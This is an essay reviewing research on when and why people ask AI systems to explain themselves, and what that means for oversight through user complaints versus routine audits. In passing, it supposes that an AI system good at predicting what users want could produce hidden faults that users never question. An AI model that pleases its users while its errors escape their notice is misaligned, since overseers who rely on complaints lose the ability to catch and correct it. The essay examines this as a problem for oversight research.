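# When People Ask AI Systems to Explain Themselves, and What That Means for Oversight

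## What does it mean to ask an AI system for an explanation, and why would oversight depend on it?

When an AI system recommends, writes or does something, the person using it can ask why. This is an *explanation request*, whether they type a question, press a button or file a formal request. Psychologists and computer scientists study what leads people to make these requests and what they do with the answers. Their findings matter for oversight, which is how people find and correct an AI system's mistakes, because many everyday checks begin only when a user questions something.

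A traveller might ask an AI assistant to book her a flight to Lisbon on Friday. On earlier trips the assistant chose the direct flight at nine in the morning, but this time the confirmation shows an afternoon flight with a change in Madrid. The assistant planned around a dentist's appointment in her calendar for Friday at nine. She had cancelled that appointment by phone last week but never deleted the entry. The booking is a mistake, and she is probably the only person who could catch it.

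### From noticing to acting

She has to read the confirmation closely enough to notice the afternoon departure, and the difference has to bother her. If she assumes the morning flight was full, she has no further question and the mistake goes uncorrected. If the difference does bother her, researchers can record a *need for explanation*, which is a person's reported wish to know why, whether or not she asks.

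Many people who want an explanation never ask for one. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) point out that a system may make it hard to ask questions, and that people who feel ignorant of the subject may hold back. Their model of the explanation process also allows for users who never become curious.

Suppose she asks, and the assistant replies that it avoided a nine o'clock appointment. The reply accurately describes what the assistant did, but it helps her only if she notices that it rests on a false premise and then rebooks her flight.

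A failure at any of these steps ends the check, so the chances multiply. Suppose, using invented figures, that 80% of travellers in her position notice the change, 70% of those want to know why, half of those ask, 70% of the askers understand what went wrong, and 90% of those fix it. None of these figures looks alarming alone, but only about 18% of the travellers would fix the problem (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9). If nobody notices the change, the result is zero whatever the other four figures are.

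People can sometimes catch an AI system's mistake without asking for an explanation. For example, a traveller who sees that the system booked the wrong flight can cancel it without asking why. Counts of explanation requests therefore miss some successful checks. They also include questions from people who are curious but don't suspect a mistake.

Researchers rarely follow one person through the whole sequence. Most measure only one or two steps, and the measure they choose limits what they can conclude.

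| Step | What researchers can record | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Whether the person spots a changed or faulty output | Whether she cares |
| Wanting to know why | Ratings of curiosity or of the need for an explanation | Whether she would take the trouble to ask |
| Asking | Clicks on a "why" button, typed questions, formal requests | Whether she reads the answer |
| Understanding | Reading time (a weak sign), comprehension tests, predictions of what the system will do next | Whether she would change anything |
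| Acting | Corrections, cancellations, complaints | Whether the explanation had any part in it |

Hoffman and colleagues advise against assuming that one measure can stand in for another. They propose separate measures for satisfaction with an explanation, understanding of the system, curiosity, trust, and the joint performance of person and machine. They cite older research on simulated industrial plants, in which operators could run the process well even though their understanding of it was limited or wrong.

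The same authors offer a short checklist for researchers to give to people who have just asked for an explanation. Its six possible reasons for asking include surprise at what the AI did, wanting to know what it will do next, and wanting to confirm that one understands it correctly. The checklist is a sensible way to learn why people ask, but because only askers fill it in, it can't show why other users didn't ask. Those users may matter more for oversight.

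### Explanations on demand and explanations always shown

A designer could print a reason under every booking so that the traveller doesn't have to ask for one. An explanation that appears with every output is *always shown*, while an *on-demand explanation* appears only when the user asks for it. The choice between them determines which steps the user has to take herself.

There is a fairly strong case for AI systems to explain themselves only when someone asks. In *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review of some forty years of research, Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021) argue that explanations are often unnecessary and become useful at particular moments, such as when something surprises the user. They describe a simulated diagnosis system whose explanations affected users' trust and satisfaction only at critical points, when errors were occurring or the diagnosis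 was changing. An effect on trust and satisfaction does not show that users caught the errors. Because an algorithm may struggle to predict when explanations will be useful, they suggest letting users request them as needed.

That remedy relies on the user, rather than the system, to notice when an explanation is needed. It suits the traveller with the strange itinerary, who knows that something is off, but does little for one whose booking looks normal. If explanations were always shown, she might see the phrase "to avoid your dentist's appointment" without having thought to ask. She would still have to read it, though, and a reason attached to every routine booking is easy to skip. Mueller and colleagues criticize developers who give everybody the same generic explanation and assume that this makes the system explainable.

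Requests also differ in scope. "Why did you book the afternoon flight?" is about one output, and researchers call the answer a *local* explanation. "How do you choose flights?" is about the system in general, and the answer is a *global* explanation. In the diagnosis research that the review describes, local explanations improved users' immediate satisfaction with decisions, while global explanations affected their final judgments of how well they understood the system.

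The two questions help catch mistakes in different ways. Asking the local question reveals the outdated calendar entry behind this booking. Asking the global one might reveal that the assistant treats every calendar entry as fixed, which would help the traveller foresee errors on trips she has not yet planned. But the local question has to be about something specific in an output, and people who see nothing odd there have little reason to ask it.

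### Fire alarms and police patrols

Political scientists worked on a version of this problem long before AI assistants existed. A legislature delegates work to government agencies and can't watch everything they do. The US Congress seemed to put little effort into monitoring its agencies directly, so some scholars concluded that it was neglecting its duty. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, replied that Congress was relying on a different kind of oversight.

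Magazinnik (2020), in *The Bureaucracy*, a set of university lecture slides, explains their distinction between two kinds of oversight. In *police patrol* oversight, Congress itself looks for problems by reading documents, commissioning studies, sending people into the field and holding hearings. In *fire alarm* oversight, it enables citizens and interest groups to monitor agencies by giving them access to information and standing to sue, and by making it easier for them to organise.

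They think legislators would prefer alarms mainly because the people affected by an agency's decisions bear most of the expense of monitoring, while Congress spends its own time on matters its constituents care about. Legislators can also claim credit for resolving a grievance, which benefits them but not necessarily the public. Wikisum's *McCubbins and Schwartz*, an unsigned student summary whose archivist does not vouch for its accuracy, gives another reason: legislators often state their goals so vaguely that violations are hard to detect until someone complains.

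Alarms can also deter misconduct without being triggered, because officials who expect a complaint have a reason to behave. Kriner (2009), in *Can Enhanced Oversight Repair "The Broken Branch"?*, treats this deterrence as a key part of the argument. If it succeeds, an observer sees very little active oversight, because there is little to correct. But an observer would also see very little oversight if agencies were misbehaving in ways that nobody could detect.

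In *user-triggered oversight*, the AI counterpart of the fire alarm, someone examines an action only if a user questions or complains about it. In a *routine audit*, the counterpart of the patrol, someone examines actions chosen by a rule or at random, whether or not anyone complained. An airline-booking company that reviews a random 2% of its assistant's bookings is running a routine audit. If it reviews only the bookings customers dispute, its oversight is user-triggered.

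A good deal of the reasoning about Congress carries over. The traveller sees her own booking anyway, at no cost to the company, and she knows better than any auditor what she wanted. Much of the practical oversight of AI accordingly rests on people like her:

- In a chat, a user who doubts an answer can type a follow-up question.
- Some recommendation systems and decision aids have a "why" button beside the output.
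- AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, may show a *permission prompt*, a message asking the user to approve an action before the agent takes it, which protects her only if she stops to question the action instead of clicking "approve".
- Customers and members of the public can complain to the company that runs a system or to a regulator.
- Some laws, notably in Europe, give people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions about them.

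### What an alarm needs

This works only if someone notices the harm. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, describe a fire alarm as an easily noticed and reliable notice of bad performance that takes almost no effort from the person in charge. They call whoever raises it a *sentinel*, and much of the research since 1984 is about how sentinels fall short.

Some people can't easily tell what is happening to them. *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions* (Bawn, 1994) discusses a model with two interest groups. The organised group understands the consequences of an agency's proposal without effort, while the unorganised one has to work to find them out. An ordinary user of an AI system is usually closer to the unorganised group. She can check a departure time at a glance, but checking whether the assistant compared all the available fares would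 take her an evening.

Other sentinels notice errors but have no wish to complain. Cameron and Gordon take an example from the economist Canice Prendergast's work on agencies that provide services, where clients protest when they are denied a benefit but keep quiet when they are granted one, whether or not they deserve it. Students do the same with grades. If an assistant books its user a better seat than her employer's travel rules allow, she is unlikely to report the error.

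If a judge acting as a sentinel dissents at every small deviation from the Supreme Court's doctrine, the Court may learn to ignore the dissents. Cameron and Gordon compare this problem to the boy who cried wolf.

Harmed groups will raise the alarm, but somebody then has to respond, and Hall and Miler (2008) observe that political scientists knew much less about what makes an individual legislator do so. Kriner's figures on the Iraq war show how wide the gap between alarm and response can be. Congress held fifty hearings critical of the war's conduct between the invasion in 2003 and the end of 2006, while the president's party controlled it, and sixty-five in the next fifteen months under the opposition. Most or perhaps all of the alleged abuses examined in the later hearings were already known before control changed. In AI, the traveller's complaint may likewise reach a company that does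 nothing.

The body being supervised can also shape the alarm. Magazinnik presents an objection from the political scientist Rachel Potter that agencies respond to the procedures legislators impose on them, and can write rules in their own favour before anyone else acts. AI companies have at least as much room to do this, since the firm that builds an assistant usually also decides whether it has a "why" button and what the button shows when pressed.

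### Visible and hidden faults

The afternoon flight is a *visible fault*, an error or harm that the user recognises as a departure from what she wanted. If the assistant had instead booked the usual direct flight at nine, the traveller would have been pleased. But it might have bought a ticket she couldn't change, even though her plans were uncertain and a flexible ticket cost only slightly more. That would be a *hidden fault*, where the output is wrong but looks to her like what she wanted.

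Whether a fault is hidden depends on who is looking and when. A travel agent might have spotted the ticket conditions immediately. The traveller will discover them if her meeting moves, but by then the money will be gone. People can also be surprised when there is no fault. If the assistant had found a faster and cheaper flight than usual, the traveller would have experienced an *expectation violation*, a difference, for better or worse, between what a person expects and what happens.

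Suppose that 1,000 bookings contain 40 visible faults and 10 hidden ones. If travellers catch 18% of the visible faults by asking, they find about seven. A random audit of 2% of bookings finds one fault on average, even if the auditors never miss anything. User-triggered oversight finds more faults in total and costs the company less, but it finds none of the hidden ones, however many bookings there are. The audit finds about one hidden fault for every 5,000 bookings made. Which method is better depends on how many faults are hidden and how much harm they do, and the company can't learn either from the number of complaints.

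Cameron and Gordon review models of elections in which voters can see a politician's actions but the consequences are delayed or obscure. Politicians may then gain by taking popular actions they know are useless or harmful. An AI system could produce a similar pattern without any such motive if it improved at *preference prediction*, or predicting what its user will want or approve, faster than it improved at being right about things the user can't check.

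If people ask for explanations mainly when they get a result they did not expect, they will ask less often when a system predicts their preferences well. That would be partly good, since a system that books the right flight needs less questioning. The open questions are whether people would also stop questioning outputs with faults they cannot see, and whether anything else would catch those faults if they did.

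## What makes people ask "why?" about anything?

Psychologists were studying what makes people ask "why?" long before AI assistants existed. Surprise appears in nearly all of their accounts, along with other triggers. Which trigger looks strongest depends a good deal on whether the researchers recorded people's thoughts, curiosity ratings or choices.

Psychologists call the state that moves a person to seek an answer to a "why" question *explanation-seeking curiosity*. People feel it about very few things. *A functional approach to explanation-seeking curiosity* (Liquin and Lombrozo, 2020) points out that hardly anybody wonders why a particular tree is 57 feet tall, although someone who thought the species never grew past 50 feet might.

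### Unwelcome and unexpected outcomes

Attribution research is the branch of psychology that studies how people explain the causes of events. People in these studies may offer explanations only because a psychologist asks for them, so Wong and Weiner (1981) wanted to know when people look for causes unprompted. In five experiments, they put people in situations of success or failure, some imagined and some real, and asked them to write down whatever questions or thoughts came to mind. An attribution, as Wong later explained, is an answer to a "why" question, so "why" questions in the notes would show when people had started looking for one.

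People were most likely to search for causes when an outcome was both negative and unexpected. Wong later summarized this slightly more loosely, saying that people ask such questions after an outcome that is unexpected *or* negative. Both can be true if either feature can prompt a question and the combination prompts the most. Weiner returned to the subject in 1985, and psychologists still cite that work for the same two triggers. For example, a student is more likely to look for the reasons behind a failing grade than a passing one.

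Wong and Weiner found that when people asked themselves why something had happened, they looked first for causes in themselves after a failure and for outside causes after a success. Psychologists had often reported the opposite pattern, in which people take credit for success and blame circumstances for failure. Wong and Weiner considered this way of questioning adaptive, since a student who failed through lack of preparation can prepare better next time. If users of AI systems behave the same way, a traveller with the wrong flight may first wonder whether she typed the wrong date.

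This method calls for caution because asking people to write down questions probably prompts some they would not otherwise have thought of. People also put these questions to themselves. A student can wonder why she failed without ever asking the examiner, so the experiments are evidence about wanting to know why, and only indirectly about asking someone to explain.

### Surprise as difficulty in explaining

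Foster and Keane think the search for an explanation more or less comes before surprise, although the reverse seems natural. In *Why Some Surprises are More Surprising than Others* (2015), they argue that surprise is a person's sense of how much mental work it takes to explain an event. When something odd happens, people search their memory for knowledge that would connect it to what came before. The harder it is to find a connection, the more surprised they feel.

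Their favourite comparison is between a lost wallet and a lost belt. Someone who finds that her wallet has gone can think of several explanations at once: she dropped it, left it in a shop, or met a pickpocket. If the belt she put on that morning has gone, she has almost nothing to go on. (The only explanation the two psychologists could come up with was airport security.)

Foster and Keane (2013), in *Surprise! You've Got Some Explaining to Do*, tested the idea on 39 students, who read nine short stories and rated how surprising each ending was on a scale from 1 to 7. In one story, Rebecca swims in the sea, dries herself and notices that her skin has turned red. Other students read that it had turned turquoise. Endings with familiar explanations, such as the red skin, averaged 3.92, while endings like the turquoise skin averaged 5.73.

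That result alone doesn't favour their theory, because turquoise skin is also much less probable than sunburn, and many psychologists think surprise is a reaction to improbable events. The other half of the experiment is harder for those psychologists to explain. Before rating the endings, some students had to write down the first explanation they could think of, while the rest answered two easy questions about the story. Those who had explained the endings found them less surprising (4.40 against 5.27), although the endings were equally improbable for both groups. Foster and Keane concede that a probability theorist could find a way to accommodate this, but doubt that one would have thought of running the test. In the eight experiments of their later paper, the difficulty of explaining an outcome was the best predictor of how surprising people found it.

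If they are right, a person can stop being surprised without learning anything true. The students were reading invented stories, so they could not check their explanations and only needed one that seemed to fit. Similarly, the traveller who assumes that the morning flight was full stops being surprised whether or not her guess is true.

An experiment with babies provides similar evidence. Babies can't ask questions, but they can investigate, and Perez and Feigenson (2022), in *Violations of expectation trigger infants to search for explanations*, tested whether a surprised baby is looking for a reason or is merely excited. They showed 46 infants, aged about eleven months, a toy rolling down a ramp and behind a screen, towards a wall. When the screen was removed, some infants saw the toy resting against the wall, and the others saw it on the far side, as if it had passed straight through.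 All of them then had thirty seconds with that toy and a new one. Infants who had seen the toy beyond the wall explored it for nearly four seconds longer than the new toy, while those who had seen it resting against the wall showed no preference.

Twenty more infants saw the impossible event, but this time the experimenter then turned the wall round to reveal a large hole, and the infants lost interest in the toy. A repeat with another twenty gave a similar result, though the difference from the first group was borderline (p = 0.05). Across both groups, the infants who looked longest at the hole were the most ready to ignore the toy that had puzzled them. Infants in the first experiment who looked for a long time at a solid wall showed no such pattern, which makes it less likely that the odd-looking wall merely distracted the others. The samples are small, and I wouldn't rely much on the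 exact figures, but the results suggest that even before people can speak, a plausible explanation is enough to end their search for one.

### Events that don't fit the map

Philosophers have also asked which events *call for* an explanation. Wong and Yudell (2015; a different Wong) propose that an event does when it does not fit a person's "map" of the world, meaning her theory of how things work. Liquin and Lombrozo (2018), in *Determinants and Consequences of the Need for Explanation*, illustrate this view with a colleague who wins the lottery the day after reading in a fortune cookie that he would. On most people's maps, fortune cookies are not connected to lottery draws, so the match between prediction and result calls for an explanation.

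Wong and Yudell deny that an event's low probability is enough to make people ask why it happened, and so does Stephen Grimm, who offered a rival account in 2008. Grimm thinks people feel the need for an explanation when they can easily imagine that things might have gone differently. A good explanation then identifies what made the difference between the actual outcome and the imagined one.

Both accounts mainly describe when it would be *reasonable* to want an explanation. People might fail to notice that an event doesn't fit their map, or notice and not care. The accounts did rather badly when Liquin and Lombrozo ran experiments to test them as descriptions of what people do.

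### What people expect from the answer

In most theories, curiosity depends on how an event compares with what a person already knows. In the 1950s and 1960s the psychologist Daniel Berlyne emphasised novelty and surprise. George Loewenstein's influential 1994 theory is that people become curious when they notice a gap between what they know and what they want to know. The gap has to be big enough to show that there is something to learn, but small enough that they have some hope of closing it.

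Liquin and Lombrozo call such prompts *backward-looking*, and they suspected that people also look forward to what they could gain from an answer. Someone who learns why some people are allergic to cats, for example, also learns something about the immune system that applies well beyond cats. If curiosity exists to help people learn, they should be more curious when they expect to learn more from the answer. Alternatively, people may not need to think ahead, because surprise and novelty are good enough signs that there is something to learn.

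To decide between these possibilities, they ran three studies with 867 American adults. In Study 1, 195 people each read eight "why" questions, such as why most pencils are yellow and why ice cubes crackle in a drink, from a Reddit forum where users request simple explanations. Participants rated how curious they were about each question and rated it on thirteen other features, including how surprising the fact was, how confident they were of knowing the answer, whether the answer would teach them something new and whether it would be useful later. Then they chose three of the eight questions and read the answers.

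Three expectations about the answer best predicted curiosity: that it would teach the person something new, that there was something to learn from it, and that it would be useful. Surprise and gaps in knowledge also predicted curiosity, but less strongly. A statistical model using only backward-looking ratings, such as surprise and novelty, accounted for 21% of the variation in curiosity. Adding the expectations about the answer raised that to 51%.

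The philosophers' proposals fared worse. How easily people could imagine things being otherwise did not predict their curiosity, and they were slightly *less* curious about facts that fitted badly with their beliefs. Liquin and Lombrozo acknowledge that they had only one rating for each theory, and that every question in the study was one somebody had already found worth posting online. A theory about what makes a question arise in the first place might look useless in a sample that contains no unasked questions.

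Study 2, with 187 people, added questions that nobody would normally ask, such as why dogs are a type of canine. The results were much the same. Most of the ratings fell into three groups: learning about the thing itself, learning something that carries over to other cases, and surprise or novelty. Study 3 repeated the exercise with two new sets of "why" questions, and the results were different.

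| "Why" questions used | Learning about the thing | Use in other cases | Surprise and novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday facts, including unasked questions (Study 2) | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Everyday facts (Study 3a) | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Unfamiliar photographs (Study 3b) | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.37 |

The numbers show how strongly each group is related to curiosity when the other two are held constant. For the last row, participants looked at captioned photographs from the internet and rated questions that viewers had posted about them. One photograph showed two dogs on a snowy hill, and a viewer had asked why only one was on a leash. Surprise and novelty had the strongest relation to curiosity in this case.

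I think the most important qualification to all these results is that familiar facts leave little room for surprise. Everybody has known for years that pencils are yellow, but an unfamiliar photograph can surprise people, and so can a flight booking or a piece of software that an AI system has just produced. Expectations about the answer still predicted curiosity about the photographs, but anyone who used only the first two rows to judge how people respond to AI would probably underestimate how much surprise matters.

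All three studies are correlational, as Liquin and Lombrozo acknowledge. Participants rated their curiosity and the usefulness of the answer within the same few minutes, so being curious about a question may have led them to think its answer useful. To show that expected usefulness causes curiosity, researchers would have to vary expected usefulness and see whether curiosity changed. Participants were also given the questions, whereas in ordinary life people have to think of a question themselves and may fail to.

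### From curiosity to a choice

The choices in Study 1 are closer to real explanation requests because people received the answers they picked. Liquin and Lombrozo report the results as odds ratios, where 1 would mean no relation. When a person's curiosity about a question was one standard deviation higher, the odds of choosing it were 1.69 times as high. Everyone chose three of eight questions, so a typical question had a 37.5% chance of being chosen. With curiosity one standard deviation higher, that chance would be about 50%.

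In a separate model that included all thirteen other ratings at once, three of them made a difference:

- expecting to learn something new had an odds ratio of 1.44, which would raise the same 37.5% to about 46%;
- a gap in knowledge had one of 1.26, raising it to about 43%;
- surprise had one of 1.17, raising it to about 41%.

Surprise only just reached statistical significance. Expected usefulness, which had been among the best predictors of curiosity, predicted people's choices when considered alone but added nothing detectable to this model. Their choices mainly reflected the prospect of learning something, so it would be an overstatement to say that they picked the answers they thought they could use.

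Choices were also much harder to predict than curiosity. The backward-looking ratings explained 5% of the variation in what people chose and 21% of the variation in curiosity. Adding expectations about the answer raised these figures to 9% and 51%. Part of the gap may come from the study's design, which required everyone to choose three of the eight questions, however many they were curious about. Even so, a theory that explains half of the variation in how curious people feel may explain very little of what they go on to ask.

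Liquin and Lombrozo's earlier research suggests something similar about the *need for explanation*. They had 72 adults rate how much each of eight questions demanded an explanation, on a seven-point scale, and then choose three to have answered. Each extra point was associated with about 20% higher odds of choosing the question. The relation is real, but weak enough that people could often agree that something needs explaining and then pick a different question.

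Effort can keep people from asking about things they want to know. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* (Liquin, 2026) reports three experiments on effort and curiosity with 419 people, using trivia questions rather than "why" questions. In the first experiment, participants had to press a key either 15 or 60 times to see an answer, and they knew which it would be before rating their curiosity. The number of presses made no difference to their curiosity, which averaged 3.53 for 15 presses and 3.56 for 60 on a seven-point scale.

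In the second experiment, some participants could skip the rest of the key-pressing if they gave up the answer. They pursued 49% of the easy answers and 41% of those that took more effort, although they were again nearly equally curious about both. The third experiment replaced the key-pressing with word puzzles that people might fail to solve, and effort again affected whether they sought answers but not how curious they were.

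This is better evidence than a correlation because Liquin randomly chose which answers would take more work. The extra work was only about six to eight seconds of key-pressing. If people treat "why" questions like trivia questions, which nobody has shown here, a company that moved its "why" button into a menu would get fewer requests even if users wanted explanations just as much. The company could then mistake the drop in requests for satisfaction.

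### Bad news about other people and other things

The two lines of research seem to disagree on one point. Wong and Weiner found that bad outcomes make people look for causes, but in Liquin and Lombrozo's studies, people were no more curious about negative facts than about neutral or positive ones.

Liquin and Lombrozo suggest that their questions were too impersonal, since none was about the participants' own lives or their success or failure at something they were trying to do. That seems right to me. A student who fails an exam needs to know what went wrong before the next one, whereas few people need to know why ice cubes crackle. The researchers also measured different things. Wong and Weiner collected the thoughts people had after an outcome, while Liquin and Lombrozo collected ratings of questions written by strangers. Liquin and Lombrozo's result is therefore weak evidence against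 Weiner's claim about outcomes that people care about, though it does count against the broader claim that people are curious about anything bad.

Bad *people* may be an exception. In *People are curious about immoral and morally ambiguous others*, Wylie and Gantman (2023) asked 305 adults to choose whether to learn more about a person others had supposedly rated as morally good, bad, ambiguous or average. They chose good and bad people about equally often, and both more often than ambiguous or average people. This looks more like an interest in unusual people than in immorality.

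A later experiment in the same series, with 239 people, let participants choose between seeing a person's face and reading about the person's actions and experiences. The odds of choosing to read were about two and a half times as high for bad people as for good ones. Wylie and Gantman interpret this as a search for explanations. However, the text mostly described what the person had done, such as feeding flood victims or kicking a dog, and wanting to hear about a bad deed isn't quite the same as wanting to know the reason for it.

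### What this predicts

This evidence suggests that people ask "why?" when something surprises them, but also when a bad outcome matters to them, when they have a gap in their knowledge, or when they hope to learn something. What they expect from the answer can matter more than how surprised they are.

Suppose the assistant books the traveller an afternoon flight by mistake. She is surprised, but its explanations have always been some version of "based on your preferences". She expects to learn nothing from another one, so she will probably rebook without asking, and the mistake will not come to light. Another traveller gets exactly the flight he wanted but still asks why, because he books a trip every week and would like to know how the assistant weighs price against time.

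Even when a system predicts preferences very well, therefore, some people will probably still ask questions because they hope to learn something. There is no reason to think those people would happen to be looking at the faulty outputs.

Hidden faults are the hardest case because they give the user little reason to be curious. They don't surprise her, and she thinks she already knows why the system produced the output. People often think they understand things better than they do. In experiments by Rozenblit and Keil (2002), which Liquin and Lombrozo discuss, participants greatly overestimated how well they understood objects such as zippers and helicopters, and lowered their estimates only after trying to explain how the objects worked. A user who is happy with her booking has no reason to try explaining the system's output, so she may not notice the gap in her understanding.

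## Do people want an explanation when an AI system surprises them?

People generally say they want an explanation when an AI system does something they didn't expect, and most say they don't need one when it does what they expected. They also spend longer on an AI's advice when it contradicts their own opinion. Researchers know much less about whether people who are surprised actually ask for an explanation.

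### What people say they want

When non-experts ask an AI system "why?", they often want to know why it didn't do what they expected. Spillner, Zargham and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Uncommon Ground*, give the example of a household robot that helps bake a birthday cake and then leaves it on the patio table. If its owner asks why, telling her that the cake has to stay cool won't help much, because she already knows that. She wants to know why the cake isn't in the fridge, and the answer is that it doesn't fit.

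In that case the robot was right and the owner was missing a fact. But if she already knew the cake was too big and still thought the patio was the wrong place for it, she would want to correct the robot. She would ask the same question either way, so a surprised user may not yet know whether she has found a mistake. This is an argument rather than an experiment, and it concerns everyday systems that people generally trust.

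Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, measured how strongly people's wish for an explanation is related to their surprise. Their 33 volunteers (students, doctoral researchers and faculty members) read about a kitchen robot that did something unexpected in each of several household tasks. In one, a person asks the robot to load the used cups into the dishwasher, but it first goes to the dishwasher and opens it, leaving the cups on the table. Participants rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted the robot to explain itself.

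Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds (not the probability) of wanting an explanation by 3.30. If the ratings went into the statistical model unchanged, it implies that about 42% of people who were not at all surprised (a rating of 1) would want an explanation, rising to about 71% at a rating of 2 and 89% at a rating of 3.

The 42% is high for people who felt no surprise, perhaps because saying yes took no effort. The robot also did something odd in every scenario, so the survey can't show how many people want explanations of ordinary behaviour. The volunteers gave 120 answers between them, and Wang and colleagues report no adjustment for the same person answering several times, so the true range of uncertainty is probably wider than the published 1.93 to 5.62.

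The order of the questions may also have affected the answers. Before participants said whether they wanted an explanation, they had to write down why they thought the robot had acted as it did. Some may have realized that they had no idea, while others may have found a reason that satisfied them. Few people stop to write down a reason when a real machine puzzles them.

Participants then rated six possible explanations for each action. As with the cake, they wanted the particular fact they were missing. The highest-rated kind of explanation, at 4.38 out of 5, gave the circumstances behind the action: the dishwasher was closed, and the robot couldn't open it with its hands full. Longer lists of everything the robot believed or intended scored lower. A bare statement that the robot was opening the dishwasher averaged 1.53, and a reminder of its overall task averaged 1.59.

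Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues (2023), in *Influence of context on users' views about explanations for decision-tree predictions*, found something similar with software that predicts, for example, whether a childcare centre will accept a child. A parent might expect a child who already has good childcare to go on the waiting list. Some explanations acknowledged that expectation, then gave the reason this child would get priority. Participants found such explanations especially valuable when they had expected a different outcome. In a second experiment, participants chose follow-up questions about a prediction of their risk of heart disease. The most popular was what would have to change for the prediction to be different. Choosing a question is closer to asking for an explanation, although the researchers supplied the questions.

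The clearest evidence about outputs that people expected comes from *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems* (Riveiro and Thill, 2022). Riveiro and Thill described scenarios involving a text classifier, a program that sorts writing into categories, and asked people what kind of explanation they would prefer. When the classifier's output matched expectations, most people wanted no explanation. Those who did want one mostly wanted to know which features of the text had led to the result.

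When the output did not match what people expected, the explanation they preferred depended on how the researchers asked. Participants who chose from a list disagreed about which explanation was best, while those who answered in their own words slightly preferred an explanation of how the classifier worked internally. Designers should therefore be wary of relying on one questionnaire to learn what surprised users would ask.

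All these researchers raised the subject of explanations themselves, but in *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026), some participants brought it up unprompted. They solved problems with an AI that made some of the moves, then answered questions about what they disliked about it and what it should do differently. Five complained that they couldn't follow its reasoning or asked for explanations. One suspected it of choosing wrong moves on purpose, and another couldn't always tell whether it was helping. Five complaints are too few to show how common the feeling is, but they show that puzzling behaviour can make people doubt a system's intentions as well as its competence.

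People also want explanations for reasons that have little to do with surprise. For *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 32 people without technical training about AI-assisted decisions in health, safety, finance and education, and had them choose and sort cards showing different forms of explanation. Besides resolving a disagreement with the AI, the uses for an explanation included checking for bias, learning from the system and deciding how far to trust it.

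Someone worried about bias may want reasons even for a prediction she agrees with, and she might catch a hidden fault. This fits Liquin and Lombrozo's finding that curiosity depends heavily on what people hope to gain from an answer. However, the interviewers had already shown the interviewees a dozen forms of explanation, which makes it easier to think of uses for them.

### Two, five or ten matches

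Most people in these surveys judged invented situations. In *Does transparency matter when an AI system meets performance expectations?*, Sun, Liao and colleagues (2026) instead gave participants what seemed to be their own results. They built a fictitious dating site and recruited 227 single people in the United States, who answered the usual questions about their interests and what they look for in a partner.

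*To explain or not?*, Penn State's press account of the experiment, reports that the site then told everyone it normally generated five "Top Picks" for each user. Some people saw five, with a message confirming that this was normal. Others saw two or ten, with a message that five was typical but the system had found a different number this time. Sun and colleagues also had the site give people no explanation of its algorithm, a brief one or a detailed one. The three numbers of picks and three levels of explanation made nine groups of about 25 people each.

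The reported outcomes are how much people trusted the system and how well they felt they understood it. Neither measures whether people wanted an explanation or asked for one. People can come to trust a system more after reading an explanation they never wanted, although one that restores trust after a surprise has presumably met a need. According to Penn State, participants could request more information about their results, but its account doesn't give the number who did.

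The press account and the paper's abstract differ on which explanation worked best:

| Top matches shown | Paper's abstract | Press account |
|---|---|---|
| Two, fewer than promised | Detailed | Detailed |
| Five, as promised | Brief | None needed |
| Ten, more than promised | Detailed | Brief |

The abstract deserves more weight because it is the researchers' own summary of their peer-reviewed results, while a press account simplifies them for the public. Sun's remarks to the press office also fit the abstract better. Sun called people who got more matches than promised "curious" and linked greater transparency to greater understanding and trust among them. Neither account gives the groups' average scores, though, and with about 25 people in each group, a modest difference between brief and detailed explanations could easily be due to chance.

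The two accounts agree on the broader point that people had less use for an explanation when the site delivered what it had promised. But the site announced when a result was unusual, so participants didn't have to notice this themselves. An assistant that books the wrong flight rarely reports the mistake, so the user would usually have to notice it.

The site also varied only the number of matches, which is a poor measure of their quality. A user shown five unsuitable people would have been in the group that supposedly needed the least explanation. The site also set the expectation itself. If it had promised two matches, users who got two would not have been disappointed. A company can therefore make its system less surprising by promising less, without improving the system.

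Explanations can also change how satisfied users see a system. Springer and Whittaker (2018) studied a system that judged from people's writing whether their emotions were positive or negative. Showing how it worked made some people think it more accurate and others think it less accurate, depending on whether its judgment had matched their expectations. When the judgment had clashed with a person's expectations, transparency limited how far their opinion of the system fell. But transparency could make people think the system less accurate when its judgment had matched what they expected.

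People who had no complaint about a result became less sure of the system once they saw how it worked. A designer who wants users to trust the system might take this as a reason to leave the explanation out, but for oversight it could be a reason to include one. The explanation would help oversight only if the new doubts were justified, and a drop in perceived accuracy doesn't show whether they were.

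### How long people look

Spillner and some of the same colleagues began studying attention by accident in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025). They had planned to compare different ways of presenting AI explanations and assumed that participants would read them.

Their online participants each judged fifteen cases based on real data about Portuguese university students. They used a student's grades, credits, family background and debts to predict whether the student would graduate or drop out, supposedly so that struggling students could get extra help. They made a first choice, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final choice. Some saw only the recommendation, while others also saw which facts had counted most towards it, shown through coloured highlighting, a bar chart or text. The AI was right in eleven of the fifteen cases.

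The 283 people in the analysis spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice in 44.8% of cases, and the median time for a final decision was 5.9 seconds. About a quarter of the people had no explanation to read, which may account for some of the speed. Final decisions took about 54% as long when the AI's recommendation matched a person's first choice as when it differed.

Much of the extra time people took when the AI contradicted them may have gone into reconsidering their decision, so the difference doesn't prove that people skip explanations they agree with. The measured time covered both reading and deciding, and a person whose choice the AI has contradicted must decide whether to give way, while one whose choice it has confirmed can just click. The researchers found no significant sign that the ratio between the two times depended on the type of explanation, or on whether there was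 one at all.

A stranger result came from a test of attention that the researchers added in their second round of data collection. They hid an instruction inside one of the explanations, telling the reader to choose the wrong answer, against both the student's data and the AI's recommendation. Of the people who received this test, 87% failed it. (That is a share of the second round only, since nobody in the first round took the test.)

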